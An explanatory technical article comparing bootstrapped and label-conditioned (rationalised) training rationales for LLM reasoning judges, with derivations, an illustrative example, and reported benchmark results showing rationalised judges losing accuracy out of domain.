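# Rationalisation versus bootstrapping in training reasoning judges, and why label-conditioned rationales may fail out of domain

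## What a reasoning judge is and where its training rationales come from

A reasoning judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning about one or more answers (the rationale) and then gives a verdict or a score. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and to supply the reward when they train new ones. To train a judge, they need examples of good judging. Most of the data they have records which answer people preferred but not why, so the rationales have to come from somewhere else.

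Training rationales commonly come from two sources. In *rationalisation*, developers give a model the correct verdict, have it write a justification, and then train the judge to produce that justification from a prompt that omits the verdict. In *bootstrapping*, the judge writes its own rationales without seeing the correct verdict, and developers use the verdict only to separate the rationales that reach it from those that don't. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Generative Reward Models*. They found that the two judges were about equally accurate on data like their training data, but that the rationalised judge was far less accurate than the bootstrapped one on a different benchmark. The reason for that gap is still unsettled.

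### One preference pair

Training rationales are built from preference pairs. In one example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The label records which answer was judged better, in this case A.

The pair doesn't include a reason for the label. One reader might prefer A because the user asked for two species and B names three, while another might prefer B because it is more informative. An untrained judge model's rationale covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, repeatedly credited B with more detail, and chose B. After training, the same model's rationale cited the request for two species and chose A. The verdict depended on which criterion the rationale used. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this criterion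 choice in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, and they distinguish it from how rigorously a judge applies a criterion. Criterion choice can decide the verdict on a question of helpfulness, whereas on a maths problem the criterion is obvious and the verdict depends on rigour.

A training item $(x, y_A, y_B, c^\star)$ consists of a prompt, two answers and a label. The judge reads the first three, writes a rationale $r$, and then gives a verdict $c$, either A or B. Some judges grade a single answer instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, mostly use judges that score one answer with a whole number from 0 to 9.

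### Judges and scalar reward models

Judges matter most where no program can check the answer. A unit test can check whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so a model judges the output instead. A judge can rank finished systems during evaluation or score a second model's outputs during training, when an optimiser pushes that model towards outputs that score well. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) was used for training. It reasoned over two responses and returned helpfulness scores and a forced ranking. The developers optimised their model against this judge but did not release the judge.

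The older tool for both jobs is the Bradley-Terry reward model, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the internal state at the last token into one number, $s$. The probability that A beats B is then

$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model gives A a 73% chance of being the preferred answer. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the model's output as a single score per answer. The user gets only that score, so if it is wrong, there is no argument to inspect.

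In an intermediate design, a language model reads both answers and immediately predicts the verdict token, "A" or "B". *GRAM* (2025) describes this generative type alongside the scalar one. The generative model needs no extra layer. It also needs no rationale, so a preference dataset contains everything needed to train it, as it does for a Bradley-Terry model. Training a reasoning judge also requires rationales, which the dataset lacks.

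Writing that text also uses tokens at run time. When the Indic judge was capped at 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on the JudgeBench benchmark fell from 88.3% to 83.7% because some responses hit the limit before reaching a verdict.

### Filling in the missing rationales

One remedy is to ask people for their reasons, and some datasets include them. Hong and colleagues, for example, train on one- or two-sentence explanations that annotators wrote alongside their preferences. Explanations this short give the deciding criterion but not the longer comparison that a judge has to produce. People also write explanations carelessly. In one set of human explanations for common-sense questions, the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears word for word more than 400 times.

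That detail comes from *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, which introduced both bootstrapping and rationalisation. The paper studied question answering and did not involve judges. It used GPT-J, a public language model with 6 billion parameters. Its premise was that a model can write its own rationales if the right answers are known. The loop runs as follows.

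1. Show the model a few worked examples (ten, for the common-sense questions) and have it write a rationale and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the right answer marked in the prompt. This is the hint. For a question about where grapes go just before checking out, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the option "grocery cart".
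4. Keep those new rationales that do end in the right answer, and delete the hint from the prompt, so that each training example looks as if the model had solved the question unaided.
5. Fine-tune the original model on both sets together.
6. Start again at step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy levels off.

Steps 1 and 2 are bootstrapping, and steps 3 and 4 are what Zelikman and colleagues call rationalisation. The fine-tuning in step 5 always restarts from the original model, to limit overfitting.

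The hint lets the model learn from questions that the filter would otherwise discard. Keeping only right answers works like a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a question the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training update. Once the model fails every remaining question, it can learn nothing more from the loop. When the hint gives it the correct answer, the model can reason backwards to a justification, which adds the hard question to the training set.

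Another way to get rationales for hard questions is to sample more attempts, with more randomness, until one succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues tried this and got worse models. The extra attempts included more right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsensical. Ten attempts also took about ten times as long as one.

### What the hint added in STaR

Accuracy rose on both of the main question sets, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K, but by quite different amounts. CommonsenseQA contains five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems.

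| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J trained to give answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| Share of training questions that entered through the hint | 8.5% | 0.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, the gain brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model thirty times its size. On GSM8K, the gain was about eight questions out of 1,319, and the version with rationalisation had ten more rounds of training. Zelikman and colleagues do not consider this gain substantial.

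The hint helped most visibly in arithmetic, mainly early in training. A single round of training with rationalisation raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without the hint it had to become good at one length before it made progress on the next.

These results are a weak guide to what happens when rationalised text makes up the whole training set. In STaR, it covered at most about a tenth of the questions used on CommonsenseQA. Rationalisation also made the training set larger and harder, so the benefit may come as much from the added questions as from the rationales written for them. Nearly all the tests used new questions from the same source as the training data. In the one exception, a model trained with rationalisation solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which were longer than any it had trained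 on. This result favours the method, but adding longer numbers is a modest change of task, and Zelikman and colleagues give no matching figure for a model trained without rationalisation.

### The trouble with two options

STaR explicitly assumes that a rationale that ends in the right answer is probably better than one that does not. This assumption weakens as guessing gets easier. On a five-way question, a random guess succeeds one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks with a high chance level, such as binary decisions, "yield many poor rationales", and they leave how to filter out bad reasoning in such tasks as an open problem.

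A pairwise verdict has two possible answers, so a judge that guesses is right about half the time. Suppose a judge can settle 60 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 40. It will guess right on about 20, so the filter keeps about 80 rationales, a quarter of which come from lucky guesses. With five options, the same judge would guess right about 8 times, and lucky guesses would account for about 12% of the rationales kept.

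Bad reasoning of this kind is easy to find even among STaR's five-way questions. One question is where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model's only argument was that squirrels are not small dogs, and it then gave the right answer, "tree".

Rationalisation removes the need to guess, but it makes the filter even weaker, because a model can pass it by copying the hint. In one variant of the experiment, Zelikman and colleagues included some hinted examples in the training data, and the resulting model learned that the answer always matched the hint. On one question, it wrote that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at the airport, then concluded "train station", which was the marked option. Both methods therefore let through rationales that do not support their verdicts, bootstrapping because the model can guess correctly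 and rationalisation because the answer is in the prompt.

### Two prompts for the same pair

Mahan and colleagues applied STaR to judges and turned its two halves into separate training recipes. The prompts below, filled in for the question about ocean animals, show the difference most clearly.

| | Bootstrapping | Rationalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Material in the prompt | The question, answer A, answer B | The question, answer A, answer B |
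| Request | Compare the two answers, explain briefly, then print a verdict of A or B | "Explain why response A is better than response B" |
| When the label comes in | After the rationale, to check the verdict | Before the rationale, as part of the request |
| Prompt in the training example | The request to compare | The request to compare, with the label removed |

Both prompts begin with the same instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh factors such as relevance and accuracy, and ignore the order and length of the answers. These instructions are odd in the rationalisation prompt, because its final line already decides the outcome.

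As the last row of the table shows, a rationalised judge learns to respond to "compare these" with text that a model wrote in response to "explain why A is better". Such text can show early commitment, which means that it states or implies the verdict at the start, so the later sentences support the verdict but do not help decide it. By contrast, the trained judge in the ocean example, which was bootstrapped, first faulted A for lacking depth and praised B for its detail, then noted that B names three species where the user wanted two, and only then chose A.

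### From rationales to a trained judge

The simplest way to use a set of rationales is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to raise the probability of given target text. For a judge $\pi$, the target is the rationale $r$ followed by the verdict $c$, and training minimises $-\log \pi(r, c \mid x, y_A, y_B)$. The judge does not receive the label as an input, however the rationale was produced.

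SFT has no use for failures. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does: it trains on pairs of texts, raising the preferred one relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $r_w, c_w$ for a rationale that reached the right verdict and $r_l, c_l$ for one that reached the wrong verdict on the same item, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r_w, c_w \mid x, y_A, y_B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_w, c_w \mid x, y_A, y_B)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r_l, c_l \mid x, y_A, y_B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_l, c_l \mid x, y_A, y_B)}\right),$$

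where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model restrains the change. Bootstrapping produces both halves of such a pair as a by-product, because a judge that samples several rationales for one item will often get some right and some wrong.

Online reinforcement learning removes the fixed dataset. The judge samples rationales and verdicts, receives a reward when a verdict matches the label, and is updated. The updated judge then samples again. Hong and colleagues describe this as the dominant way to train judges in 2026. It keeps the central feature of bootstrapping, which is that the label is used only to score the verdict afterwards. It also needs no labelled reasoning traces, as *JURIST* (2026) notes of its own judge for computer code.

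The source of the first rationales still matters. Liu and colleagues began with SFT on the reasoning of a much larger model, then applied reinforcement learning and found that this second stage mainly reduced malformed outputs, from between 5% and 10% of cases to under 1%. When they skipped the SFT stage, the judges were less useful for training other models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning failed to produce a good judge from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model, so training had to start from a model that already reasoned before responding.

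Rationales are often called on-policy or off-policy to describe whether they suit the judge that trains on them, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a model's behaviour. Lambert explains that on-policy data, in the strict sense, comes from the current version of the model, though people who work on preference training also count data from a slightly earlier version. For a judge, a rationale is on-policy if the judge would itself produce it from the prompt it sees at test time, and off-policy otherwise. A rationale the judge wrote itself can therefore be off-policy if the label was in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues described rationalisation as an off-policy estimate in 2022, and Mahan and colleagues suspect that training on off-policy rationales caused the failure on the second benchmark.

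Test items are in-domain if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-domain if they come from a different source or task. Mahan and colleagues trained one group of judges on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and tested them in-domain on held-out pairs from the same set. Their out-of-domain test was RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of answer pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

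Their main scores use a majority vote, in which the judge samples 32 rationales with verdicts for each item and the most common verdict counts as its decision. A reasoning judge can reach verdict A on one attempt and B on the next, and the vote averages out some of that noise. A Bradley-Terry model gains nothing from repetition because it returns the same number every time.

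## What showing the label does to the training data, in theory

Bootstrapping and rationalisation both use the label, and developers can train a judge on either kind of rationale with the same supervised loss. But bootstrapping trains the judge on a filtered sample of the rationales it generates without seeing the label, whereas rationalised text may not resemble anything the judge would generate that way.

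### What the filter selects

Let $u$ stand for everything the judge reads (the prompt and both answers), let $c^\star$ be the label, and write $p$ for probabilities under the judge before a round of training. The judge writes rationale $r$ with probability $p(r \mid u)$, then gives the labelled verdict with probability $p(c^\star \mid u, r)$. Its overall chance of being right is a sum over every rationale it might write:

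$$p(c^\star \mid u) = \sum_r p(r \mid u)\, p(c^\star \mid u, r).$$

Bootstrapping keeps a sample only if the verdict matches the label. A rationale therefore appears in the filtered set in proportion to $p(r \mid u)\,p(c^\star \mid u, r)$, and dividing by the total gives

$$p(r \mid u, c^\star) = \frac{p(r \mid u)\, p(c^\star \mid u, r)}{p(c^\star \mid u)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, and the distribution on the left is the posterior over the judge's own rationales, given that they ended in the right verdict. It stays fairly close to the judge's ordinary writing. Because $p(c^\star \mid u, r)$ cannot exceed 1, filtering can make a rationale at most $1/p(c^\star \mid u)$ times as common as before. The limit is a factor of two for an item the judge gets right half the time, and a factor of five for an item it gets right one time in five.

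A rationaliser (the model that writes with the label in its prompt) draws from another distribution, $q(r \mid u, c^\star)$. Zelikman and colleagues write it as $p(r \mid x, y)$, the usual symbol for a posterior, but putting a label in a prompt is not the same as applying Bayes' rule. A model that reads "Explain why response A is better" produces text that usually follows such a request. That text need not match the rationales that the judge would have written when choosing A, even if the same network produces both. There is also no limit on how much more common a rationale can become. A sentence that the judge would write once in a million attempts could be the rationaliser's standard opening.

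### The missing weight

Suppose the aim is to raise $\log p(c^\star \mid u)$, so that the judge reaches the label more often without a hint. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, work out the gradient for question answering. For a judge $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, which equals $p$ at the start of the round, it becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c^\star \mid u) = \sum_r p(r \mid u, c^\star)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r, c^\star \mid u).$$

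The right-hand side is supervised fine-tuning on rationales from the posterior, which are the rationales that bootstrapping collects. To get the same gradient from hinted rationales, multiply and divide by $q$:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c^\star \mid u) = \frac{1}{p(c^\star \mid u)}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[\, w(r)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(r, c^\star \mid u) \,\big], \qquad w(r) = \frac{p(r \mid u)\, p(c^\star \mid u, r)}{q(r \mid u, c^\star)}.$$

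The factor $w(r)$ is an importance weight. It is small for a rationale that the rationaliser writes often but the judge would rarely write, and also for one that would not lead the judge to the label. *RAVR* (2025), a method for training reasoning models with a reference answer in view, arrives at the same ratio.

Zelikman and colleagues called rationalisation an off-policy estimate, treating the hinted model as the proposal distribution, which supplies samples in place of the intended distribution. Such an estimate needs importance weights, but STaR does not apply them. Neither does the loss that Mahan and colleagues use for their rationalised judge, so every hinted rationale counts equally.

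Leaving the weight out does not make the training pointless. For any $q$ whatever,

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^\star \mid u) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c^\star \mid u, r)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(r \mid u, c^\star)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(r \mid u)\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution lies from another. With the rationaliser fixed, unweighted training on its output raises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the quantity of interest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, show that the gap between the two sides is the divergence of $q$ from the true posterior. The judge can therefore raise the bound in two ways: it can become likelier to reach the label, or it can imitate the rationaliser more closely and narrow the gap. If the hinted rationales already resemble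 the posterior, there is little gap to narrow. If they don't, much of the apparent progress may be imitation, which guarantees nothing about verdicts on new items.

The correction needs more than one rationale per question because, in practice, Zhou and colleagues scale the weights for each question to sum to 1. A lone rationale would always get a weight of 1, however poor it was.

### Attempts to train with the answer in view

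Statisticians call an unobserved quantity such as $r$ a latent variable. A standard way to train a model that has one is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between sampling the missing quantity from its posterior and training as if those samples were real data. Several groups have treated chains of reasoning as latent variables. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) trains a sampler to match the posterior, then fine-tunes the language model on the sampler's output. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) uses the same framework and approximates the posterior by sampling. This work tests what happens when developers account for the weight, though none of it concerns judges.

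Phan and colleagues tried weighting each hinted rationale by the product, over its tokens, of the unhinted probability divided by the hinted probability. Where the two distributions disagree, most of these ratios fall below 1, balanced by rare large ones that a small sample usually misses. Long rationales therefore got low weights, and training produced shorter and shorter text until some runs gave empty rationales.

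Careful tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the hinted model wrote almost exactly what the unhinted model would have written, mistakes included, and added the correct answer at the end. In one run, the hint hardly affected the reasoning. The divergence between the hinted and unhinted models was about 0.61 nats up to the final-answer section and about 42.5 nats after it. A nat is a unit of information, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.

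Phan and colleagues' procedure, TRICE, uses a hinted rationale only as a starting point and replaces it as soon as the model produces a correct one unaided. On 27 difficult reasoning tasks, TRICE reached 72.8%, against 62.0% for STaR. On the GSM8K maths problems, it reached 74.7% against STaR's 53.5%, though simply filtering several unhinted attempts did better than both, at 77.9%. These figures are weak evidence against hints, because Phan and colleagues also found that STaR memorised a fixed set of rationales in each round, which could account for much of its deficit.

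Zhou and colleagues got better results from the hint. They noticed that a hinted model can collapse into shortcuts, such as leaking the answer into the reasoning, so their algorithm trains it on unhinted rationales, weighted by how reliably each leads to a correct answer. This keeps its writing close to that of the unhinted model. The hinted model then writes eight responses to each question. To keep the weights from varying too much over thousands of tokens, they replace the product of the ratios with its per-token geometric mean, which introduces some bias. The final training set combines the highest-weighted response with an existing worked solution from a larger model.

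With a model of 4 billion parameters, this method averaged 55.7% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.2% when the sampling model did not see the answer. The training data covered only maths and code, yet the hinted version also did better on two general benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (45.3% against 40.5%) and MMLU-Pro (65.5% against 61.5%). So showing the answer to the model that writes the rationales does not by itself ruin performance out of domain. But this method trained the hinted model to stay close to the unhinted one and used weights, and a program could check the answers to most of the questions.

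Another problem remains even when developers penalise the hinted model for straying from the unhinted one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* that the usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, is asymmetric. It discourages hinted rationales that the unhinted model would rarely write, but it does not require them to cover everything the unhinted model writes. Some of the unhinted model's ways of reasoning may therefore get no training, and the model may fall back on them at test time, when it has no hint.

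To fix this, Wen and colleagues draw about half of the rationales with the answer shown and half without, then correct for the mixture with a ratio like the one above. The even split beat a mixture that was 90% hinted, which beat one that was 90% unhinted. They also retrained several earlier methods under matched settings. *RAVR*, which samples with the answer shown, averaged 47.8% over nine benchmarks. Four methods that sample from the question alone scored between 44.7% and 47.9%, and the mixed method scored 50.2%. The hint helped here mainly when combined with unhinted text, whereas Mahan and colleagues trained their rationalised judge on hinted rationales only.

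### Which items enter the training set

Showing the label also affects which items the judge learns from. Mahan and colleagues sample each preference pair once per training run. If the judge gets an item right 20% of the time, that item enters the bootstrapped set with probability 0.2. It always enters the rationalised set, because the rationaliser can write a rationale for any label.

Over a whole dataset, this shifts the balance towards easy pairs. If the judge gets 100 pairs right 90% of the time and another 100 right 20% of the time, the filter keeps about 90 of the easy pairs and 20 of the hard ones, so hard pairs fall from half of the data to 18%. Zhou and colleagues show that this bias follows from the mathematics of filtering, which weights each item by the model's accuracy on it. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward has the same bias. Under GRPO, a widely used variant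 that rescales rewards within each group of attempts, the 90% item gets six times the weight of the 20% item, compared with 4.5 times under plain filtering.

Rationalisation was originally meant to improve coverage, which should help in-domain. If the judge gets a pair right only 20% of the time, it usually prefers the wrong answer, so it has something to learn from that pair. Zelikman and colleagues add that unhinted samples come from questions on which the model is already confident, so they give a weaker training signal than hinted ones, at least in the first round.

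Rationalisation covers every pair, including those with mistaken labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels are mistaken and that the judge picks the truly better answer 80% of the time, whatever the label. Out of 100 pairs, the bootstrapping filter keeps 72 with correct labels and 2 with mistaken ones, so mistakes make up under 3% of the bootstrapped set. In the rationalised set they remain at 10%, each with a written argument in its favour. However, the filter cannot distinguish mistaken labels from hard items, because it discards any pair where the judge's answer differs from the label.

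### Where the loss falls

For a rationale followed by a verdict, the supervised loss splits into two terms:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r, c^\star \mid u) = \underbrace{-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid u)}_{\text{rationale}} \; \underbrace{-\log \pi_\theta(c^\star \mid u, r)}_{\text{verdict}}.$$

The rationale term is usually far larger than the verdict term. A 150-token rationale with an average loss of 0.5 nats per token contributes 75 nats, while a verdict contributes only 0.69 if the judge gives two options even odds. Training therefore mostly teaches the judge to reproduce the rationale's wording. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues' model reached 74.7% when trained on its own rationales, but only 58.6% when trained on human-written solutions. They suggest that supervised training may put more weight on style than on substance, since the way someone expresses an argument takes far more information to encode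 than the argument itself.

When a hinted rationale states the verdict early, the roles of both terms change. If it opens with "Response A is better because", the text has already given the answer before the judge reaches the final verdict, so the verdict term is close to zero. The loss for choosing between A and B falls instead on the second word of the rationale, before the judge has written any reasoning. Training on that word is the same as training a model to output a verdict immediately. The sentences after it can change how the judge defends the verdict, but not the verdict itself.

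The same conclusion follows from what the judge would learn if the training worked perfectly. The judge never sees the label, so the best it can do is to reproduce the average of the rationaliser's texts for the two labels:

$$\pi_\theta(r \mid u) = \sum_{c \in \{A, B\}} P(c \mid u)\, q(r \mid u, c),$$

where $P(c \mid u)$ is how often items like this one carry label $c$. If the texts for A and B diverge in the first sentence, sampling from this mixture means choosing a verdict from $u$ alone and then writing the matching defence.

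Bootstrapped rationales behave differently because of how filtering acts on each token. Write $r_t$ for the token at position $t$, $r_{<t}$ for the text before it and $r_{\le t}$ for the text up to and including it. Then

$$p(r_t \mid u, r_{<t}, c^\star) = p(r_t \mid u, r_{<t}) \times \frac{p(c^\star \mid u, r_{\le t})}{p(c^\star \mid u, r_{<t})}.$$

A token becomes more common in the filtered set only if writing it improves the judge's own chance of reaching the label. If the judge normally begins by restating the request and listing each answer's faults, filtering leaves much of that opening unchanged. The texts for A and B then diverge later, when the reasoning starts to favour one of them. A judge that normally announces its verdict first will still do so after filtering, so bootstrapping does not remove that habit if the judge already has it.

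The hint can also produce a correct verdict that doesn't follow from the rationale, as in the run where Phan and colleagues found the correct answer attached to unrelated reasoning. The verdict term is then large, and the judge can reduce it only by learning to ignore the rationale it has just written. Either way, training makes the verdict depend more on surface features of the item and less on the rationale.

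### An invented example

Suppose a judge writes two kinds of rationale. In 60% of its samples, it checks both answers against the request and reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. In the other 40%, it just asserts a verdict and is right 50% of the time. One of STaR's rationales is an example of assertion. When asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text, the model restated the question and immediately answered "meeting", which was the correct option.

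This judge is right $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$ of the time. Filtering raises the share of checking rationales to $0.54/0.74$, or 73%, because checking succeeds more often. Suppose a rationaliser, which doesn't need to check anything, lowers that share to 20%, and each trained judge copies the mixture in its training data. Suppose training also teaches each judge a surface cue, such as a preference for longer answers, that makes asserted verdicts 90% accurate in-domain but is no help elsewhere.

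| | Untrained judge | Bootstrapped judge | Rationalised judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales that check | 60% | 73% | 20% |
| Accuracy in-domain | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy out-of-domain | 74% | 79% | 58% |

In-domain, checking and asserting are now equally accurate, so the two judges get the same test score. Out of domain, the accuracy of asserted verdicts falls back to 50%. The bootstrapped judge then scores $0.73 \times 0.9 + 0.27 \times 0.5 = 79\%$, and the rationalised judge scores $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 58\%$, which is worse than with no training.

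The importance weight would correct the mixture. If we treat each kind of rationale as a single outcome, a hinted rationale that checks gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.9/0.2 = 2.7$, and one that asserts gets $0.4 \times 0.5/0.8 = 0.25$. Multiplying the rationaliser's 20% and 80% shares by these weights gives 0.54 and 0.20, so rationales that check again make up 73% of the total.

In this example, the bootstrapping filter raises the share of checking only while checking is more accurate on the training data than asserting a verdict. Once the judge has learned the cue, asserted verdicts pass the filter as often as checked ones, so further rounds leave the share of checking at 73%.

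These numbers are illustrative and are not evidence about real judges. The most important assumption is that only 20% of the rationaliser's rationales check the deciding criterion. If knowing the label helped the rationaliser find that criterion, so that 80% of its rationales checked it, the same arithmetic would give the rationalised judge 82% out of domain, higher than the bootstrapped judge.

### Five candidate explanations

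There are five possible explanations for why a judge trained on label-conditioned rationales might do well in-domain but badly elsewhere. They could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

Mahan and colleagues' own hypothesis is *off-policy mismatch*. The judge learns to reproduce text unlike its own on familiar items, but on unfamiliar ones it writes rationales unlike those it trained on, and it has had no practice reaching verdicts from them. If so, the label matters only because it changes the text. Rationales from a different model should do similar harm even if that model never saw the label, and the harm should grow as the text becomes less probable under the judge. Further training on the judge's own rationales should reverse the harm.

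If *early commitment* is the cause, the position of the verdict matters more than the source of the text. A reader should be able to predict the final verdict from the first sentence of the rationale, and cutting or replacing the rest should rarely change that verdict. The rationalised judge should perform about as well as a model trained on the same pairs to give only a verdict. Hinted rationales that state their conclusion only at the end should close most of the gap, even though they are still off-policy.

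Showing the label may also cause a *loss of expressed uncertainty*. The bootstrapped judge in the ocean example first favoured B, then chose A. A model that already has the label can skip such a false start, and a judge trained on its text may learn to reconsider less often. If so, the rationalised judge should hedge and reverse itself less, with the largest drop on unfamiliar or difficult items, where a first impression is most likely to be wrong. Its repeated samples should also agree with one another more often when it is mistaken. Later experiments on reasoning models test this idea more directly.

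Plausible rationales for wrong or noisy labels would harm the judge by teaching it bad criteria. To defend a wrong label, a rationaliser has to find some virtue in the worse answer, and the judge then learns to reward that virtue. In-domain accuracy could stay high, because the held-out labels come from the same source and share its systematic errors. The out-of-domain gap between the rationalised and bootstrapped judges should shrink if developers carefully relabel the training data or drop pairs where the judge confidently disagrees with the label. Adding wrong labels should hurt the rationalised judge more than the bootstrapped one.

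*General drift from the base model* can happen with or without the hint. Heavy fine-tuning on one dataset can erode the base model's abilities, including some that RewardBench tests but the training data does not. Mahan and colleagues trained their rationalised judge with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate for their bootstrapped judges. If drift is responsible, a bootstrapped judge trained at that higher rate should also fail, a rationalised judge trained at the lower rate should hold up better, and unrelated skills should decline along with judging. Drift is hard to separate from off-policy mismatch, because text to which the judge assigns low probability has a higher loss and tends to produce larger updates, even at the same learning rate.

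## The direct comparison: one base model, two sources of rationales

In October 2024, Mahan and colleagues trained bootstrapped and rationalised judges from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. A larger or newer model might behave differently.

### Three judges, two training sets

Mahan and colleagues call their bootstrapped judges STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO, after the training method each uses. Their rationalised judge, STaR-Rationalizer, uses the same SFT loss as STaR-SFT.

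They ran each method on UltraFeedback and on a second dataset, UltraInteract. UltraInteract has pairs of worked solutions in maths, code and logic, so a judge trained on it has to reason about someone else's reasoning. In both cases, they used RewardBench as the out-of-domain test.

Training ran in three rounds, each on a separate third of the dataset. In the first round, the base model wrote rationales for the pairs and trained on them. In each later round, the judge from the previous round did the same. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model each time, but Mahan and colleagues kept training the latest one, so the effects accumulate. They describe a single schedule for all the methods, which suggests that the rationalised judge wrote the hinted rationales itself in later rounds. To keep the number of training steps similar, they made three passes over each third of UltraFeedback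 and one over each third of UltraInteract.

### Accuracy after each round

The scores below are percentages of pairs judged correctly, by majority vote over 32 samples.

| Judge and round | Trained on UltraFeedback: in-domain | Trained on UltraFeedback: RewardBench | Trained on UltraInteract: in-domain | Trained on UltraInteract: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | about 67.5 (inferred) | 77.8 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
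| STaR-SFT, round 1 | 68.62 | 77.34 | 75.03 | 74.20 |
| STaR-SFT, round 2 | 67.67 | 77.60 | 79.18 | 74.52 |
| STaR-SFT, round 3 | 67.38 | 77.05 | 80.10 | 72.03 |
| STaR-DPO, round 1 | 71.28 | 81.27 | 86.46 | 78.04 |
| STaR-DPO, round 2 | 72.98 | 81.94 | 88.40 | 79.92 |
| STaR-DPO, round 3 | 73.58 | 82.60 | 90.23 | 79.20 |
| STaR-Rationalizer, round 1 | 73.05 | 75.83 | 85.11 | 68.61 |
| STaR-Rationalizer, round 2 | 73.62 | 71.91 | 88.55 | 61.37 |
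| STaR-Rationalizer, round 3 | 73.22 | 69.48 | 90.77 | 58.16 |

The inferred figure comes from the abstract, where Mahan and colleagues report in-domain gains of 9% to 31% over the untrained judge. These gains are relative, since 90.2 is 31% more than 68.8. A score of 73.6 after a 9% gain implies a starting score near 67.5.

After three rounds, the rationalised judge and STaR-DPO score within about half a point of each other on both in-domain tests. On RewardBench, the rationalised judge trails STaR-DPO by 13 points when trained on UltraFeedback and by 21 points when trained on UltraInteract. RewardBench has roughly 3,000 pairs, so the sampling error on each score is less than two points either way.

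The rationalised judge also did worse on RewardBench than the untrained judge it started from, in every round and with both datasets. Its lowest score was 58.16%, after three rounds on UltraInteract. Guessing would score 50%, and the untrained judge scored 27.8 points above that, so those three rounds removed about 70% of its advantage over guessing.

On UltraFeedback, the first round raised the in-domain score by more than five points and lowered the RewardBench score by two, which might be an acceptable trade. Later rounds changed the in-domain score by less than a point, while the RewardBench score fell by another six. A developer who checked only the held-out UltraFeedback pairs would not have seen that further rounds were doing harm. On UltraInteract, the in-domain score was misleading, because it kept rising while the RewardBench score fell.

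The rationalised judge is best compared with STaR-SFT, which is trained with the same loss, although STaR-DPO is the strongest bootstrapped judge. The rationalised judge beats STaR-SFT in-domain, by 5.8 points on UltraFeedback and 10.7 on UltraInteract, but trails it on RewardBench by 7.6 and 13.9 points respectively. So with the loss held constant, training on hinted rationales rather than bootstrapped ones improved in-domain performance but reduced it elsewhere.

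Part of this contrast may arise because STaR-SFT learned too little from UltraFeedback to get much worse at other tasks. Its final in-domain score there is about the same as the untrained judge's. It did learn from UltraInteract, gaining 11.3 points in-domain and losing 5.8 on RewardBench, while the rationalised judge gained 22.0 and lost 19.6. However, STaR-DPO gained 21.4 points in-domain and 1.4 on RewardBench, so a large gain on UltraInteract does not have to make a judge worse at other tasks.

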